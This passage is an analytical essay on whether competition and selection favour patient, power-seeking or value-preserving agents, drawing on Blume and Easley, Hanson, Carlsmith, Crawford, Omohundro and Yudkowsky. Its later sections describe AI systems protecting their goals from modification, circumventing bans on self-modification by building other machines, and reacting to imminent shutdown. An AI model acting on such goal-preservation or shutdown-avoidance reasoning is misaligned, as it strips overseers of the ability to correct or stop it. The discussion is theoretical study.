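Ramsey's conjecture about patient households has a counterpart for markets in which traders are uncertain and disagree about the future. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley proved that in certain economies, a trader's long-run survival depends only on how patient the trader is and how accurate their beliefs are. Alvaro Sandroni had found in 2000 that accurate traders survive in a more specific economy, where income comes from assets with random yields, like fruit trees.

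The theorem requires complete markets, in which traders can buy a claim that pays out on any possible event at any date. It also requires total resources to stay between a fixed floor and a fixed ceiling. Each trader i has a discount factor βᵢ between 0 and 1, the weight the trader gives to the next period relative to the present one. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, give the result in a simple form for the case where each period's event is an independent draw, like a coin toss. Trader i's survival index is:

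sᵢ = ln βᵢ − Σ ρ(e) ln[ρ(e)/ρᵢ(e)]

Here ρ(e) is the true probability of event e and ρᵢ(e) is the probability that trader i assigns to it. The sum is zero if the trader's beliefs are correct and positive otherwise. Any trader whose index is lower than another trader's vanishes, meaning that their consumption tends to zero.

Take two traders with correct beliefs and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98. In complete markets they trade until neither can gain without the other losing. At that point, the ratio β₁ᵗu₁′(c₁)/β₂ᵗu₂′(c₂) is the same in every period t, where c is a trader's consumption and u′(c) is the value of a little more of it. Suppose both have logarithmic utility, so that doubling consumption always adds the same amount of satisfaction. Then u′(c) = 1/c, and

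c₂/c₁ = K(0.98/0.99)ᵗ

where K depends on what they started with. This ratio halves every ln 2 / ln(0.99/0.98) ≈ 68 periods. After 680 periods it is about a thousandth of its starting value. The cause is simple. With logarithmic utility, the patient trader consumes 1 percent of their wealth each period and the other consumes 2 percent.

Mistaken beliefs can cancel out this advantage. Suppose the traders bet on a fair coin every period, and the impatient one knows that it is fair. The patient trader still wins after overestimating the chance of heads at 55 percent, but at 60 percent the losses on bad bets outweigh the extra saving, and the impatient trader ends up with everything.

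The index does not depend on what a trader wants to consume. If one trader spends money on fine dinners and another spends it on hospitals for strangers, neither drives the other out, provided they are equally patient and equally well informed. Within the limits of the model, this is close to a proof of Christiano's claim.

But a trader has to be as patient as its most patient rival. A trader with a discount factor of 0.99 beats one with 0.98 but loses to one with 0.999. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley 2007) also discusses traders who follow fixed rules for saving and investing. Among these, a trader who bets according to the true probabilities and saves at least as large a fraction as anyone else is sure to do well. No steady spender can keep up with a power maximizer that saves everything, so an agent that cares about a value would have to put off its spending altogether.

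### Where the market result fails

If markets are incomplete, a trader with correct beliefs can lose to an equally patient one who is wrong. Blume and Easley construct an example in which two traders can save only by buying a single asset, which doubles in value every period. One trader knows this, and the other always expects it to triple. Given their preferences, the well-informed trader saves a quarter of their wealth each period and the optimist saves three eighths. They start equally rich, but the well-informed trader's share of their combined wealth drops to 40 percent after one period and to about 2.5 percent after nine. If the two could bet directly on the asset's return, the well-informed trader could profit from the optimist's mistake.

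In this example the optimist wins by saving more, whatever its reason for saving. An agent that loved saving for its own sake would do just as well. Patience therefore helps only as far as it leads to more saving, and a well-informed patient agent may sensibly save less than a deluded one.

The theorem can also fail when total resources keep growing. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, especially if extra consumption matters much less to them once they are rich. Suppose trader i's payoff from consuming c is c^δᵢ/δᵢ, where the value of extra consumption falls more slowly the closer δᵢ is to 1. If total resources grow at a rate g, Blume and Easley's index becomes sᵢ + δᵢg. At 3 percent growth per period, a trader with discount factor 0.98 and δ = ½ outlasts one with discount factor 0.99 and δ = 0 (logarithmic utility).

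So in a growing economy, what an agent wants affects whether it keeps its share. An agent that wants as much as possible of some good thing resembles the trader with the higher δ, and will keep saving even when it is already rich. An agent that mainly wants one population to be safe resembles the trader with the lower δ, and may start spending sooner and lose share.

These models also assume that traders honour every contract and never rob each other. Without those guarantees, a patient agent with large savings could be an attractive target, which is why Christiano's argument includes defending resources as well as gathering them.

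### Patient fanatics

Even if patient agents inherit the future, they may want terrible things. Neil Crawford's *Should we expect the future to be good?* (2024), hosted by the Center on Long-Term Risk, makes this objection to Christiano with a simulation based on the replicator equation. The simulation divides the population into three groups. "Aligned longtermists" care strongly about the far future and have values roughly like Christiano's. Fanatics, such as violent religious extremists or Nazis, also care strongly about the far future but want something very different from it. "Shorttermists" are everyone else.

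The aligned longtermists start at 1 percent of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5 per unit of time. The fanatics start at 0.2 percent and spread at 1.8, while the shorttermists spread at 1. Solving the equation with these numbers gives the following shares:

| Time | Aligned longtermists | Fanatics | Shorttermists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 4 | 7% | 4% | 89% |
| 8 | 20% | 44% | 36% |
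| 12 | 12% | 85% | 3% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 98.8% | under 0.01% |

Christiano's prediction seems to hold for the first eight units of time, as the aligned longtermists grow from 1 percent to a fifth of the population. They then decline because most of the shorttermists they were displacing are gone and the fanatics are spreading faster.

Crawford chose the rates in the simulation, so it doesn't show that fanatics will win. Crawford admits that no fanatical group is likely to spread faster than aligned longtermists forever, but finds it just as implausible that aligned longtermists would always outpace every fanatical group. In a second simulation, aligned longtermists start at 5 percent and spread steadily at 1.5, while ten fanatical groups take turns spreading at 2 and spread at 0.8 the rest of the time. Some fanatical group is always spreading faster than the aligned longtermists, but each group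 averages only 0.92, so the aligned longtermists come out ahead.

Crawford considers reasons why aligned longtermists might spread faster than fanatics. Impartial concern for others has a natural appeal, and people who hold such views are often close to the forefront of technology. But fanatical movements have grown quickly in times of fear and crisis, when people wanted simple answers and a strong group to belong to. Fanatics may also adopt new technology quickly and use it with fewer scruples. Either group might have more influence per person, aligned longtermists because they reason well and cooperate readily, or fanatics because they are willing to seize power by force.

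Crawford also questions whether patient people will outcompete impatient ones. People who think carefully about the far future know how much harm a mistake could do, how hard it is to foresee the consequences of radical action, and how unsure they are about their own values, so they hesitate to do anything drastic or irreversible. Someone who cares only about the next few years may not hesitate, and may reshape institutions for short-term advantage in ways that last for centuries.

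How much this caution hurts an agent depends on how long the competition lasts. Imagine 1,024 reckless groups that each stake everything, ten times in a row, on a fair coin toss that triples their resources or wipes them out. On average one group is left, and it owns about 58 times what all the groups started with combined. A cautious rival could easily be smaller than this survivor. But if the survivor keeps betting, it will eventually lose everything too. Blume and Easley make the same point about overconfident traders, who can earn more on average than accurate ones, but whose share of wealth tends to zero in the long run for any fixed number of traders. Recklessness is therefore most dangerous when a lucky winner can end the competition before it loses a bet.

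### Which values patience protects

A patient agent can compete first and act on its values later if acting later is nearly as good as acting now, if it still holds those values when the time comes, and if it eventually becomes safe to divert resources from competing. The first condition easily holds for an agent that wants to fill distant galaxies with happy people, but it fails for one that wants to save a particular population from starving this winter.

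If several agents meet all these conditions and reinvest everything, they grow at the same rate, so each keeps its initial share of their combined resources. An agent that starts with 1 percent still has 1 percent when the competition ends, whether it wants happy people, monuments to a dictator or paperclips. Patience therefore gives a kind agent an advantage only over impatient rivals, whatever those rivals want.

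Christiano's optimism therefore rests largely on a separate claim about people's current long-term values. He says that people tend to express generous, socially respectable preferences when they think about the distant future, and that most want their descendants to reflect before settling anything. He expects a future based on humanity's combined long-term interests to be perhaps ten times worse than one based on his own values, but probably not a thousand times worse. He concedes that his evidence comes mostly from academics and intellectuals. He also thinks that altruists would create most of the future's value even if they controlled only 1 percent of its resources, because other people would have little reason to create many happy lives.

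So the starting mix of values is especially important. *Convergence and Compromise*, part of William MacAskill's series *Better Futures* (2025), considers a mostly great future unlikely if such futures are hard to reach and nobody is trying to bring one about. Selection for patience would not create the motive to try. If none of the patient agents cared about other people's welfare at the start, then once they had outcompeted the impatient, nobody would have both the resources and the wish to promote it.

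## Which values are a handicap even for a patient agent?

Patient agents that reinvest everything keep their initial shares only if each can use whatever strategy works best. An agent that refuses to lie cannot copy a rival's fraud, no matter how patient it is.

In *Can goodness compete?*, a 2025 talk, Carlsmith separates two problems that people often confuse. The first is that competition leaves every party worse off than some alternative open to them. For example, two states that fear each other build large arsenals, though each would prefer that both kept small ones and spent the savings on something else. The second is that competition favours some values over others, even when it wastes nothing. Carlsmith thinks Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* doesn't distinguish the two well enough.

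An arms race needs a different remedy from a value that is a handicap in itself. Both states in an arms race would gain from a treaty, so they need to reach one and enforce it, and Carlsmith hopes better technology will help with that. But rivals who benefit from an agent's handicap have no reason to sign a treaty that removes it.

Carlsmith also sets aside the "alignment tax", the extra work of getting an AI to pursue a given aim at all. Even if no extra work were needed, the content of the aim could still put the AI at a disadvantage.

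### A wildfire among the stars

Carlsmith's classic example of waste that everyone regrets is a race to colonize space. Hanson (1998) modelled such a race in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* to work out how advanced civilizations would behave and what astronomers should expect to see.

In the model, colonists send out "seeds", craft that can each found a colony at an "oasis" such as a star. The colony grows for a while and then launches seeds of its own. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so it goes to whoever lands first. Colonists choose which oases to settle, how long to stay, how fast and how far their seeds fly, and how much protection to give each seed against dust and cosmic rays.

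A longer stay produces more seeds but delays their departure. Suppose a colony launches N seeds, and A seeds have to set out for one to survive the trip on average. Each colony then founds N/A new ones. If a seed lands a distance x further out, a time T after its parent colony's own founding, the lineage advances at an average speed of x/T. The fastest lineage that can keep itself going is the one that solves:

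maximize x/T, subject to N/A ≥ 1

At the frontier, N/A falls to 1. Suppose each frontier colony launches 1,000 seeds and two survive. Some colonists could leave earlier, with only 500 seeds, and still replace themselves while pulling ahead of everyone else. If anyone tries this, their descendants become the new frontier. The process stops only when a single seed survives from each oasis, so frontier colonists turn almost everything they gather into seeds that die on the way.

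They would also put a lot of resources into tougher seeds. If only one seed in a trillion survives and the danger is the same all along the route, halving the danger at every point raises the odds of survival to one in a million. Each tougher seed is then worth a million ordinary ones, so a colony would spend up to a million times as many resources on it.

None of the first colonists has to want this. If their values vary enough and the race lasts long enough, the colonists at the front will be descendants of those who did what it took to stay at the front. Hanson expects them to value mainly whatever keeps them there. Those who fall behind stay somewhat longer at each oasis, but they still want to chase the frontier instead of building a lasting civilization. They are also perfectly patient about any investment whose returns keep pace with the frontier, so patience doesn't distinguish them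 from colonists who would do something better with the stars.

In Hanson's model, colonists use up whatever supports fast growth and ignore projects with slow returns, such as capturing most of a star's light. They leave a few oases untouched. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. This might explain why the sky looks empty. One survey of 230 nearby stars like the Sun found that surrounding matter intercepted less than 1 percent of each star's light. But the sky would look just as empty if nobody had ever come this way, so its emptiness is hardly evidence for the model.

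If every colonist wanted to live at the oases, they would all gain by agreeing to slow down, but Hanson assumes that colonies are too independent to make such an agreement. Selection then fills the frontier with colonists who value the race itself and would no longer want to slow down. According to Hanson (2008), some of our descendants may want to strip their surroundings and others may prefer sustainable development, and the mix will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

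### Burning a galaxy to go 1 percent faster

Carlsmith's power maximizer arrives in a new galaxy and burns it as fast as possible, because this lets it travel to the next galaxy 1 percent faster. That difference is decisive in a long enough race. A slower fleet that starts a million light-years ahead loses its lead after another 100 million light-years, with billions still to go.

Shulman's Eudaimonians could keep up with a rival that cares less about happy lives by waiting until the competition was over to create them. But waiting doesn't help an agent that wants to preserve the resources the competition uses up.

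Suppose a fleet of settlers and an equally strong rival compete for 1,000 galaxies. A fleet that burns galaxies as it goes reaches every target before a fleet that spares them. If both burn or both spare, they split the galaxies equally. Suppose also that a burned galaxy is worth 60 percent as much to the settlers as an unburned one. The table shows the value the settlers end up with, measured in unburned galaxies.

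| | Rival spares galaxies | Rival burns galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| Settlers spare galaxies | 500 | 0 |
| Settlers burn galaxies | 600 | 300 |

A rival that wants to turn galaxies into paperclips faces the same choice. Each side does better by burning, whatever the other does, so both end up with 300 when they could have had 500. As in the arms race, both would welcome a treaty.

A power maximizer would not agree to a treaty against burning galaxies, because it loses nothing by burning them and a treaty would only give it the same 500 more slowly. The settlers burn too, since 300 is better than nothing, but they lose 40 percent of what they wanted. If burning left only a tenth of a galaxy's value, they would get 50. If it left none, copying the rival would be pointless. The strategy-stealing assumption fails here because copying the rival's moves doesn't bring the settlers the same reward.

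Carlsmith concludes that nobody can coordinate with a power maximizer to prevent the burning. That is right about a treaty in which both sides stop, but the settlers might instead offer it 600 galaxies to burn if it leaves the other 400 alone, which would give both sides more than the race does. However, the settlers would be giving the power maximizer extra galaxies to leave them alone, and it would have a strong reason to come back for the rest. Carlsmith's claim in an interview, ForeCast's *Consciousness and Competition*, is more cautious and easier to defend. He says that even if the two sides coordinate, those who wanted to use the resources have the weaker bargaining position.

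Weapons raise the same difficulty. Two ordinary rivals would both prefer smaller arsenals, but a power maximizer might like weapons for their own sake.

We can't count on such a rival being too stupid to win, even though actual locusts don't plan and a cancer kills its host and dies with it. Carlsmith told ForeCast that an effective competitor for galaxies has to build very good spaceships. A simple self-replicating blight might spread for a while, but Carlsmith expects intelligence to become an advantage eventually if the blight has to fight other agents or solve new problems.

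### Rules, means and fragile beings

Burning galaxies is a problem for any agent that wants to use them. Carlsmith lists other handicaps that depend more on exactly what an agent values.

One such value is a refusal to do certain things, like lying or killing, whatever the benefit. Suppose two companies want the same mining rights and only one is willing to bribe the official in charge. The honest company can delay paying its owners, but it can't set aside its rule against bribery, even temporarily. A company that merely disliked dishonesty could pay the bribe now and try to make up for it later.

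The most effective means may also be bad by the agent's own values. An agent that wants to prevent suffering might find that the most productive political system relies on exploited workers. Refusing to adopt that system would slow its growth, but if it adopts the system, the workers' suffering counts against whatever it later achieves. An agent that simply adds up good and bad might accept a century of exploitation for the sake of a billion good years, but few people would want such an agent to govern them.

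One reply is that cruelty doesn't help an agent compete, since liberal democracies have done so well. Carlsmith answers that a century or two of history covers very few of the possible political systems. In the interview, Carlsmith imagines a small fish that creates a bigger one, which then eats it. The bigger fish may be glad this happened, but it shouldn't create a fish bigger than itself. People can likewise be glad of the competition that produced them without wanting it to continue.

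Caring about fragile beings is also a handicap. An AI that protects humans has to guard them against germs and poisons that would not harm a rival made entirely of machines. The rival could also threaten the humans to extract concessions. The AI gains little by saving its resources for later, because the humans have to survive until then.

Some values may also spread less easily than others. A movement that promises its followers wealth and glory might recruit faster than one that asks them to give a tenth of their income to strangers. It is not obvious which side this favours in general, as with Crawford's fanatics and aligned longtermists.

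### The cost of stopping to think

An agent that stops to ask whether its plan will cause suffering loses time to one that never asks. Carlsmith notes that this holds even if the careless agent is making a mistake by its own standards and would be appalled by the answer. An agent that doesn't care what its successors value also doesn't need to use resources to prevent value drift.

A comment on the talk gives the launch of the first space probes as an important case, since people who want to reflect first may find that others have already left. But a late start matters less the further away the target is. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, calculated when it pays to wait for a faster ship. A ship that leaves a time d later, at speed v₂ instead of v₁, reaches a target at distance L first if:

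L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d

If a target is a billion light-years away and ships travel close to the speed of light, going a billionth faster makes up for a year's delay. An agent that spends a year reflecting therefore loses very little in the race for distant galaxies if that year also leads to slightly better engines. The delay could be a far bigger setback close to home, where a rival might use the year to take over the solar system.

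Sandberg also gives an example in which the initially slower group wins. One group starts with most of a solar system's resources and flies straight to a target 200 light-years away at 83 percent of the speed of light, arriving after 240 years. Its rival can reach only 55 percent and would need 361 years. If the rival first gathers resources from nearby stars, it can arrive after 214 years. It has to gather for more than 7 years but no more than 40. Sandberg points out that the first group made a serious mistake by leaving those nearby resources unclaimed.

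Carlsmith doubts that the problem of careless agents would go away even if intelligence by itself led agents to discover what is good and want it. If being wrong about one branch of mathematics made a mind more powerful, strong enough selection for power would produce minds that were good at mathematics in general but got that branch wrong. Likewise, if caring less about what is good brings an advantage, selection could weaken the desire for it even in minds that know what is good.

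### How much speed can a galaxy buy?

The galaxy example assumes that burning more resources makes a fleet noticeably faster. Sandberg shows how quickly this stops being true. Take a civilization that can turn matter into energy with no losses. It owns a mass R, makes a fraction f of it into probes and uses the rest to launch them. The energy available is (1 − f)Rc², where c is the speed of light. Accelerating the probes takes (γ − 1)fRc², where γ is a number that starts at 1 for a probe at rest and grows without limit as its speed approaches c. Setting the two equal gives γ = 1/f, and therefore:

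v = c√(1 − f²)

| Share of mass made into probes | Speed, as a percentage of light speed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 86.6% |
| 14% | 99% |
| 10% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 99.995% |

Moving from the third row to the last leaves a tenth as much mass for probes and makes them only half a percent faster. Once a fleet travels at slightly more than 99 percent of light speed, no rival can fly 1 percent faster, however much it burns.

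Practical limits may set in earlier. At γ of about 3, or 94 percent of light speed, radiation and heat start to cause problems for probes made of ordinary matter, and collisions with dust are dangerous too. Heavier shielding helps up to a point. Sandberg estimates that the solar system alone could power expansion at γ = 2, and that even an extreme γ of 100 million would require resources from a region only 464 times as wide as the one needed for γ = 2. He concludes that powering the fastest possible expansion would take a very small part of the space within reach. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's output would be enough to send small craft to every star system in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy beyond it.

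If these estimates are right, the settlers can match a power maximizer's speed and still keep nearly everything. Hanson reached a gloomier result partly because his colonists make many short hops. Selection then acts over many generations, and the time spent at each oasis lowers the frontier's average speed. A colony that uses up its oasis quickly can therefore advance faster even if its ships are no faster. Sandberg's probes travel much further between stops, so there are few generations and few stops to shorten.

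Even with a speed limit, rivals still have reasons to use up resources. Once two rivals have reached the limit, each can improve its chances by sending more probes, which Sandberg compares to lottery tickets. If every probe has the same chance of arriving first, a rival that sends nine for each one the settlers send will win nine tenths of the targets. A power maximizer would be willing to turn whole star systems into probes. Very dangerous routes could also use up enormous numbers of probes, because most would be lost on the way.

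A handicap that looks trivial in the growth model may leave an agent with nothing if the race starts before both sides can reach the speed limit. Suppose the settlers have 49 percent of all resources when the race begins and their rival has 51. If each side can see the other's plans, the rival can send the same probes to the same places slightly faster and win them all.

### Holding on to a galaxy

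Being first to a galaxy is worth little if someone else can easily take it. Military theorists call a situation defence-dominant when holding territory is much easier than conquering it. If star systems are like this, as Forethought suggests they may be, whoever settles them first could keep them indefinitely. This would protect both the settlers and a power maximizer wherever each arrived first.

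The case for defence rests mostly on distance. An invading fleet has to slow down when it arrives, and Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes a 2025 essay by Beren Millidge on the two difficulties this creates. The fleet must carry its braking fuel all the way, and its exhaust points at the defenders while it brakes, so they see it coming, possibly for thousands of years. By Sandberg's formulas, a ship that travels at 87 percent of light speed has to weigh 3.7 times as much as the payload it delivers, even with a perfect engine, and about 64,000 times as much with a fusion rocket.

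An attacker could instead fire projectiles that never slow down. Discussing Millidge's argument, 80,000 Hours explains that defenders could deflect them by beaming energy at them over a short distance, with far less energy than the attacker used to launch them.

Sandberg adds that defenders could destroy their own resources to make an invasion a net loss for the invader. A threat to do this may be hard to believe from an agent whose galaxy is full of people it cares about.

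Carlsmith, who says he is not an expert in the physics, is surprised by how confident people are that defence would win. A commenter on the EA Forum version of the talk put the chance of defence winning at about 80 percent, and estimated that doing nothing to restrain power maximizers would therefore lose about 20 percent of the future's value in expectation. This estimate assumes that nearly all the value is lost if attack wins and almost none if defence wins. The second assumption seems too optimistic unless power maximizers start with very little. If they held a tenth of all resources at the start, and defence let everyone keep their share, the expected loss would be 28 percent.

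In a reply, the commenter acknowledged that the most efficient structures in space might be too large to dodge attacks, in which case defenders would have to give them up or risk losing them. Chain reactions are another danger, for instance if someone could make stars explode. The most extreme is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a lower-energy state that would destroy everything it reached. The commenter put the chance that agents could cause it at about 40 percent but left it out of the 80 percent estimate because nobody would gain resources from it. Being able to fend off invaders with few resources would not protect anyone from an agent that was content to destroy everything.

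### Bad values can be handicaps too

A questioner at Carlsmith's talk asked whether these handicaps favour bad values or could fall on either side. Many of them can fall on either side. A dictator who wants monuments on every planet can't burn the planets for fuel, and a sadist has to keep its victims alive. A cult that forbids its members to use certain machines is as constrained as an honest company.

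Carlsmith concedes that the argument is slightly unfair, because it compares good values with whichever possible rival would do best against them. It would be very surprising if no possible rival could outcompete good values. But a handicap only matters if a rival without it exists, and Carlsmith finds some hope in the possibility that competition will never produce such a rival.

Competitors also can't be put in a single ranking with power maximizers at the top, because who wins depends on the kind of contest. Carlsmith gives the example of a shark, which beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. Similarly, an agent that burns every galaxy might win a race between galaxies but lose a long siege, because it would have nothing left to defend itself with.

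The hope is weaker if competition can produce power maximizers gradually. Another questioner pointed out that nobody today is a complete power maximizer, so the first ones will probably be partial. Carlsmith thinks the same pressure applies to partial maximizers. Agents that want power a little for its own sake may gain a small advantage over those that want it only as a means to other ends, and their successors may gain another by wanting it more.

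## Do values that resist self-modification also resist selection?

Each generation of agents can want power more than the last only if its makers allow it. An agent that would hate to see its values disappear has good reason to prevent this, and an AI system might be able to do so by copying its own goals exactly. But the agent could still lose its resources to a rival that grows faster.

### Why an agent would keep its goals

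*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their goals from modification. An agent evaluates a change to itself like any other action, by predicting the results and judging them by its present goals. An AI that wants paperclips would therefore refuse an upgrade that doubled its output but left it wanting staples instead, because the upgraded machine would make no paperclips.

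Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, considers a chess-playing robot that can rewrite itself. A better algorithm would improve its chess forever, so the robot has a strong motive to make the change. But a rewrite that subtly altered its goals would also do lasting damage, judged by its current goals. Omohundro therefore expects such systems to study themselves and write out their goals explicitly before they change anything. Forbidding them to change themselves wouldn't work for long, since a capable system would treat the ban as a problem to solve, perhaps by building another machine to run the improved code.

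The argument holds only if the agent foresees how a change would affect its later behaviour and judges that behaviour by its current goals. If it judged by the goals it would have after the change, it could get a perfect score by rewriting itself to want something trivially easy. The exact wording of the goal also matters. If the chess robot's goal is a high number in the memory register that counts its wins, it can raise that number without playing.

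An agent that meets both requirements may still gamble with its goals. Suppose each upgrade doubles the paperclip maker's output but has a 10 percent chance of leaving it with some other goal. On average, an upgrade yields 1.8 times as many paperclips, so it accepts. Ten upgrades multiply its expected output by about 357, but leave a 65 percent chance that it no longer wants paperclips. An agent that only wants one population to live in safety might refuse the same upgrades, because extra resources would add little to that population's safety.

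### When an agent would change its goals

Omohundro describes three exceptions. An agent's goal might be about its own utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes, as with a machine that wants its stored utility function to read zero. An agent short of memory might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. An agent might also deter enemies by adopting a desire for revenge, even when revenge leaves it worse off. If it can show others that it has this desire, they have more reason to leave it alone. Omohundro credits this last exception to Carl Shulman.

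The same reasoning can make an agent kinder. Suppose an AI that wants only paperclips realizes that its programmers are about to switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise once it no longer feared them. So it rewrites its goals to give the programmers' wishes equal weight with paperclips, since making some paperclips is better than making none. For this to work, the programmers must be able to read its goals and tell a real change from a fake. If the change is real, the AI has as much reason to protect its new goals as it had to protect the old ones, so it would go on caring about the programmers after they lost the power to switch it off.

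People also change their goals on purpose. Someone may want to become more compassionate, or decide to have a child, expecting to love the child in a way they can't yet feel.

Accidental changes are harder to rule out than deliberate ones, because an AI that refuses every deliberate change to its goals can still fail to notice an accidental one. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) argues that an AI's values will be locked in by default, since any change would work against what the AI is trying to achieve. But it warns that an AI whose learning algorithm keeps improving may drift away from goals that once suited humans.

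If an AI kept its goals in a file separate from the rest of its mind, it could store many copies and compare them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) points out that living things have no such file. Their values are many, often inconsistent, and spread throughout the organism. The paper argues that this variety keeps an intelligent agent adaptable, and that an agent obsessed with paperclips would never leave its narrow niche. This underrates single-minded planners, which can adopt subgoals such as learning physics or winning allies and drop them when conditions change. But if the most capable AIs do turn out to have scattered values, they will have more difficulty verifying that an upgrade has left those values intact.

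### Caring without minding whether successors care

An agent that wants a weaker population to be safe for the next thousand years has reason to give its successors the same wish. An agent that only wants to treat the population well itself may give up a fifth of its income for the population today and then build a successor that doesn't care about the population, because nothing the agent wants depends on what the successor does.

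Caring of this kind can disappear without any competition. If each redesign has a 5 percent chance of removing it as a side effect, and no one restores it, about half the lineages still care after 14 generations and only 0.6 percent do after 100. Agents that redesign themselves weekly would reach 100 generations in less than two years.

The two attitudes may look the same from outside as long as the agent makes no successors. A better test would be to offer the agent a faster successor that lacks its concern for the population and see whether it accepts.

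### What faithful copying does to selection

The Price equation, named after the geneticist George Price, separates the effects of selection from those of imperfect inheritance. Let z be a trait, for example 1 for agents that care and 0 for agents that don't. Let w be the factor by which an agent's resources grow in one generation, and Δz the difference between its successors' trait and its own. If z̄ and w̄ are averages weighted by resources, the average trait changes by:

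Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

The first term, the covariance Cov(w, z), measures selection. It is negative if agents that care grow more slowly, and zero if caring makes no difference to growth. The second term measures how far successors differ on average (E) from the agents that made them, weighted by growth.

In the opening example, w is 1.08 a year for the protector and 1.10 for the reinvestor. The covariance is −0.005 and average growth is 1.09, so the caring share falls by 0.46 percentage points in the first year, from 50 percent to 49.54 percent. Both agents copy their values perfectly, so the second term is zero and the whole decline comes from the first term, which more faithful copying would not change.

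Perfect copying protects caring completely if everyone cares equally to begin with, because selection has no differences to act on and no new ones arise. When agents differ, though, perfect copying can remove drift that was helping caring survive. In the earlier example, where a thousandth of each side's resources passed to the other type every year, the caring share levelled off at about 16 percent because drift replaced what selection took away, whereas with perfect copying it would keep falling.

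The equation also shows why an agent that greatly benefits everyone may not increase its own share. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a "Frodo gene" that saves its whole species from extinction. Those without the gene benefit as much as those with it, so the gene becomes no more common. The bridge builders in Hanson's example do even worse, because they alone pay for something that everyone uses.

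### Corporations, nanodevices and rare rivals

Yudkowsky wrote the essay to answer people who think natural selection must continue wherever resources are limited and competitors can pass on their traits. He replied that the amount of selection matters. Evolution can build complicated adaptations only if replicators differ substantially in their traits and in how fast they reproduce, and those traits keep affecting reproduction. Replicators must also inherit their traits accurately over long periods, and new ones must repeatedly make up a large fraction of the population.

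Corporations inherit too little from their parent firms for selection to build their complicated features. Much of a firm's character comes from its senior executives, who aren't copied when the firm spins off another. If a firm's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, selection can't accumulate for more than about four generations. DNA picks up only about one error per hundred million bases in each generation, so a gene with a 3 percent advantage is still the same gene after the 768 generations it takes to spread. People design the complicated features of firms, and bankruptcy only weeds out some of the results.

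Natural selection might not act on nanodevices, tiny machines that could build copies of themselves, because they would copy too accurately. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization, proposed encrypting their instructions so that changing a single bit would scramble the whole set. An assembly error might still pass from machine to machine, but Yudkowsky expects any advantage it gave to be minute, such as copying in 999.99999 seconds instead of 1,000. The faster machines would then need about 100 million doublings to double their number relative to the others, and matter would run out after a few hundred.

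This is a good argument against expecting self-copying machines to evolve something as complicated as an eye, but a much weaker argument that a value is safe from selection. Caring about a weaker population may depend on a single difference between two existing designs, and selection can favour one of them without creating anything new. A commenter on the essay made the same objection, arguing that if one nanodevice lost the circuit that stops it from copying itself, its descendants could take over in a single step.

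As in the growth model, full reinvestors that start out very rare eventually overtake the protectors, even if neither side ever makes a copying error. Encryption can keep protectors from turning into reinvestors by accident, but it has no effect on reinvestors that already exist.

Accurate copying helps against rivals that haven't appeared yet. By the rule Yudkowsky cites, a mutation with a 3 percent advantage has only about a 6 percent chance of spreading through the whole population, because most new lineages die out by chance while they are rare. But if a dozen such mutations arise independently, at least one is more likely than not to succeed. With fewer copying errors, a dozen take longer to appear.

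### The cost of checking successors

An agent can copy itself exactly using almost no resources, but if it only ever does that, it will fall behind rivals that improve. To improve without losing its values, it has to check that each new design still has them. An agent that doesn't care what its successors want can skip this check. That advantage is the most serious objection to the idea that competent agents will keep their values unchanged through any amount of competition. Being patient doesn't remove the disadvantage, because an agent can't put off checking its successors until the competition is over.

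People face a similar trade-off. Some give to charity while they are young because they fear losing the wish to give, and some believers avoid books that might weaken their faith. Both protect their values by giving up money or knowledge that could have made them more influential later. Countries have founded colonies that eventually broke away, and some of those colonies became so influential that the parent country shaped the world more than it would have by avoiding the risk.

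Suppose an agent spends a fraction v of its resources each generation on checking, and a fraction 0.1·e^(−100v) of its successors still end up with different values. The agent loses v to checking and 0.1·e^(−100v) to drift. Its total loss is smallest when 10·e^(−100v) = 1, which gives v = ln(10)/100, or about 2.3 percent.

| Spent on checking | Lost to drift | Combined loss per generation |
|---|---|---|
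| 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 1% | 3.7% | 4.7% |
| 2.3% | 1% | 3.3% |
| 5% | 0.07% | 5.07% |
| 10% | 0.0005% | 10% |

Even an agent devoted to its values should accept some errors in passing them on, because removing the last few takes more resources than it saves. A rival that is content with any capable successor loses nothing to these errors or to preventing them. If the two are otherwise equal, the careful agent's lineage loses half its standing relative to the rival's in about 21 generations and has about 3.5 percent of its original standing left after 100.

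The rival's original values don't win, though, because its descendants may want all sorts of things. Their tolerance of change lasts, because a descendant that starts to insist on particular values also has to check for them, and then falls behind. A paperclip maximizer would have the same trouble as an agent that cares about people. The objection is therefore a reason to think a future full of paperclip maximizers is less likely, but also a reason to doubt plans to build an AI that expands first and serves humans later. Such an AI would have to keep its purpose through enormous changes to itself while competing with others that didn't need to preserve any purpose.

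Selection need not favour agents that are completely indifferent to changes in their values, since agents whose successors resemble them also leave more agents like themselves. How much change selection favours may depend on the environment. Where large resources are unclaimed or technologies are untried, reckless designers can gain a lot and new designs are hard to check. In a settled world where agents can grow only by taking from others, they gain less from the risk.

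Human history provides evidence on both sides. The societies that try hardest to impose fixed values on their members are not the most powerful today, which may mean that rigidity is a handicap. But societies that suppress dissent often differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes MacAskill's argument that cultural evolution favours cultures with traits that help them entrench themselves. Both effects could be real if flexible cultures grow faster and rigid ones last longer.

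### Will checking become cheap?

The worked example assumes that checking stays equally hard in every generation. A superintelligent designer might instead work out a general theory of how to give a mind its goals, and then check each successor using very little energy. It would have a strong reason to do so, since a successor that turned against it would do far more damage than the check could. It might also need only one or a few successors.

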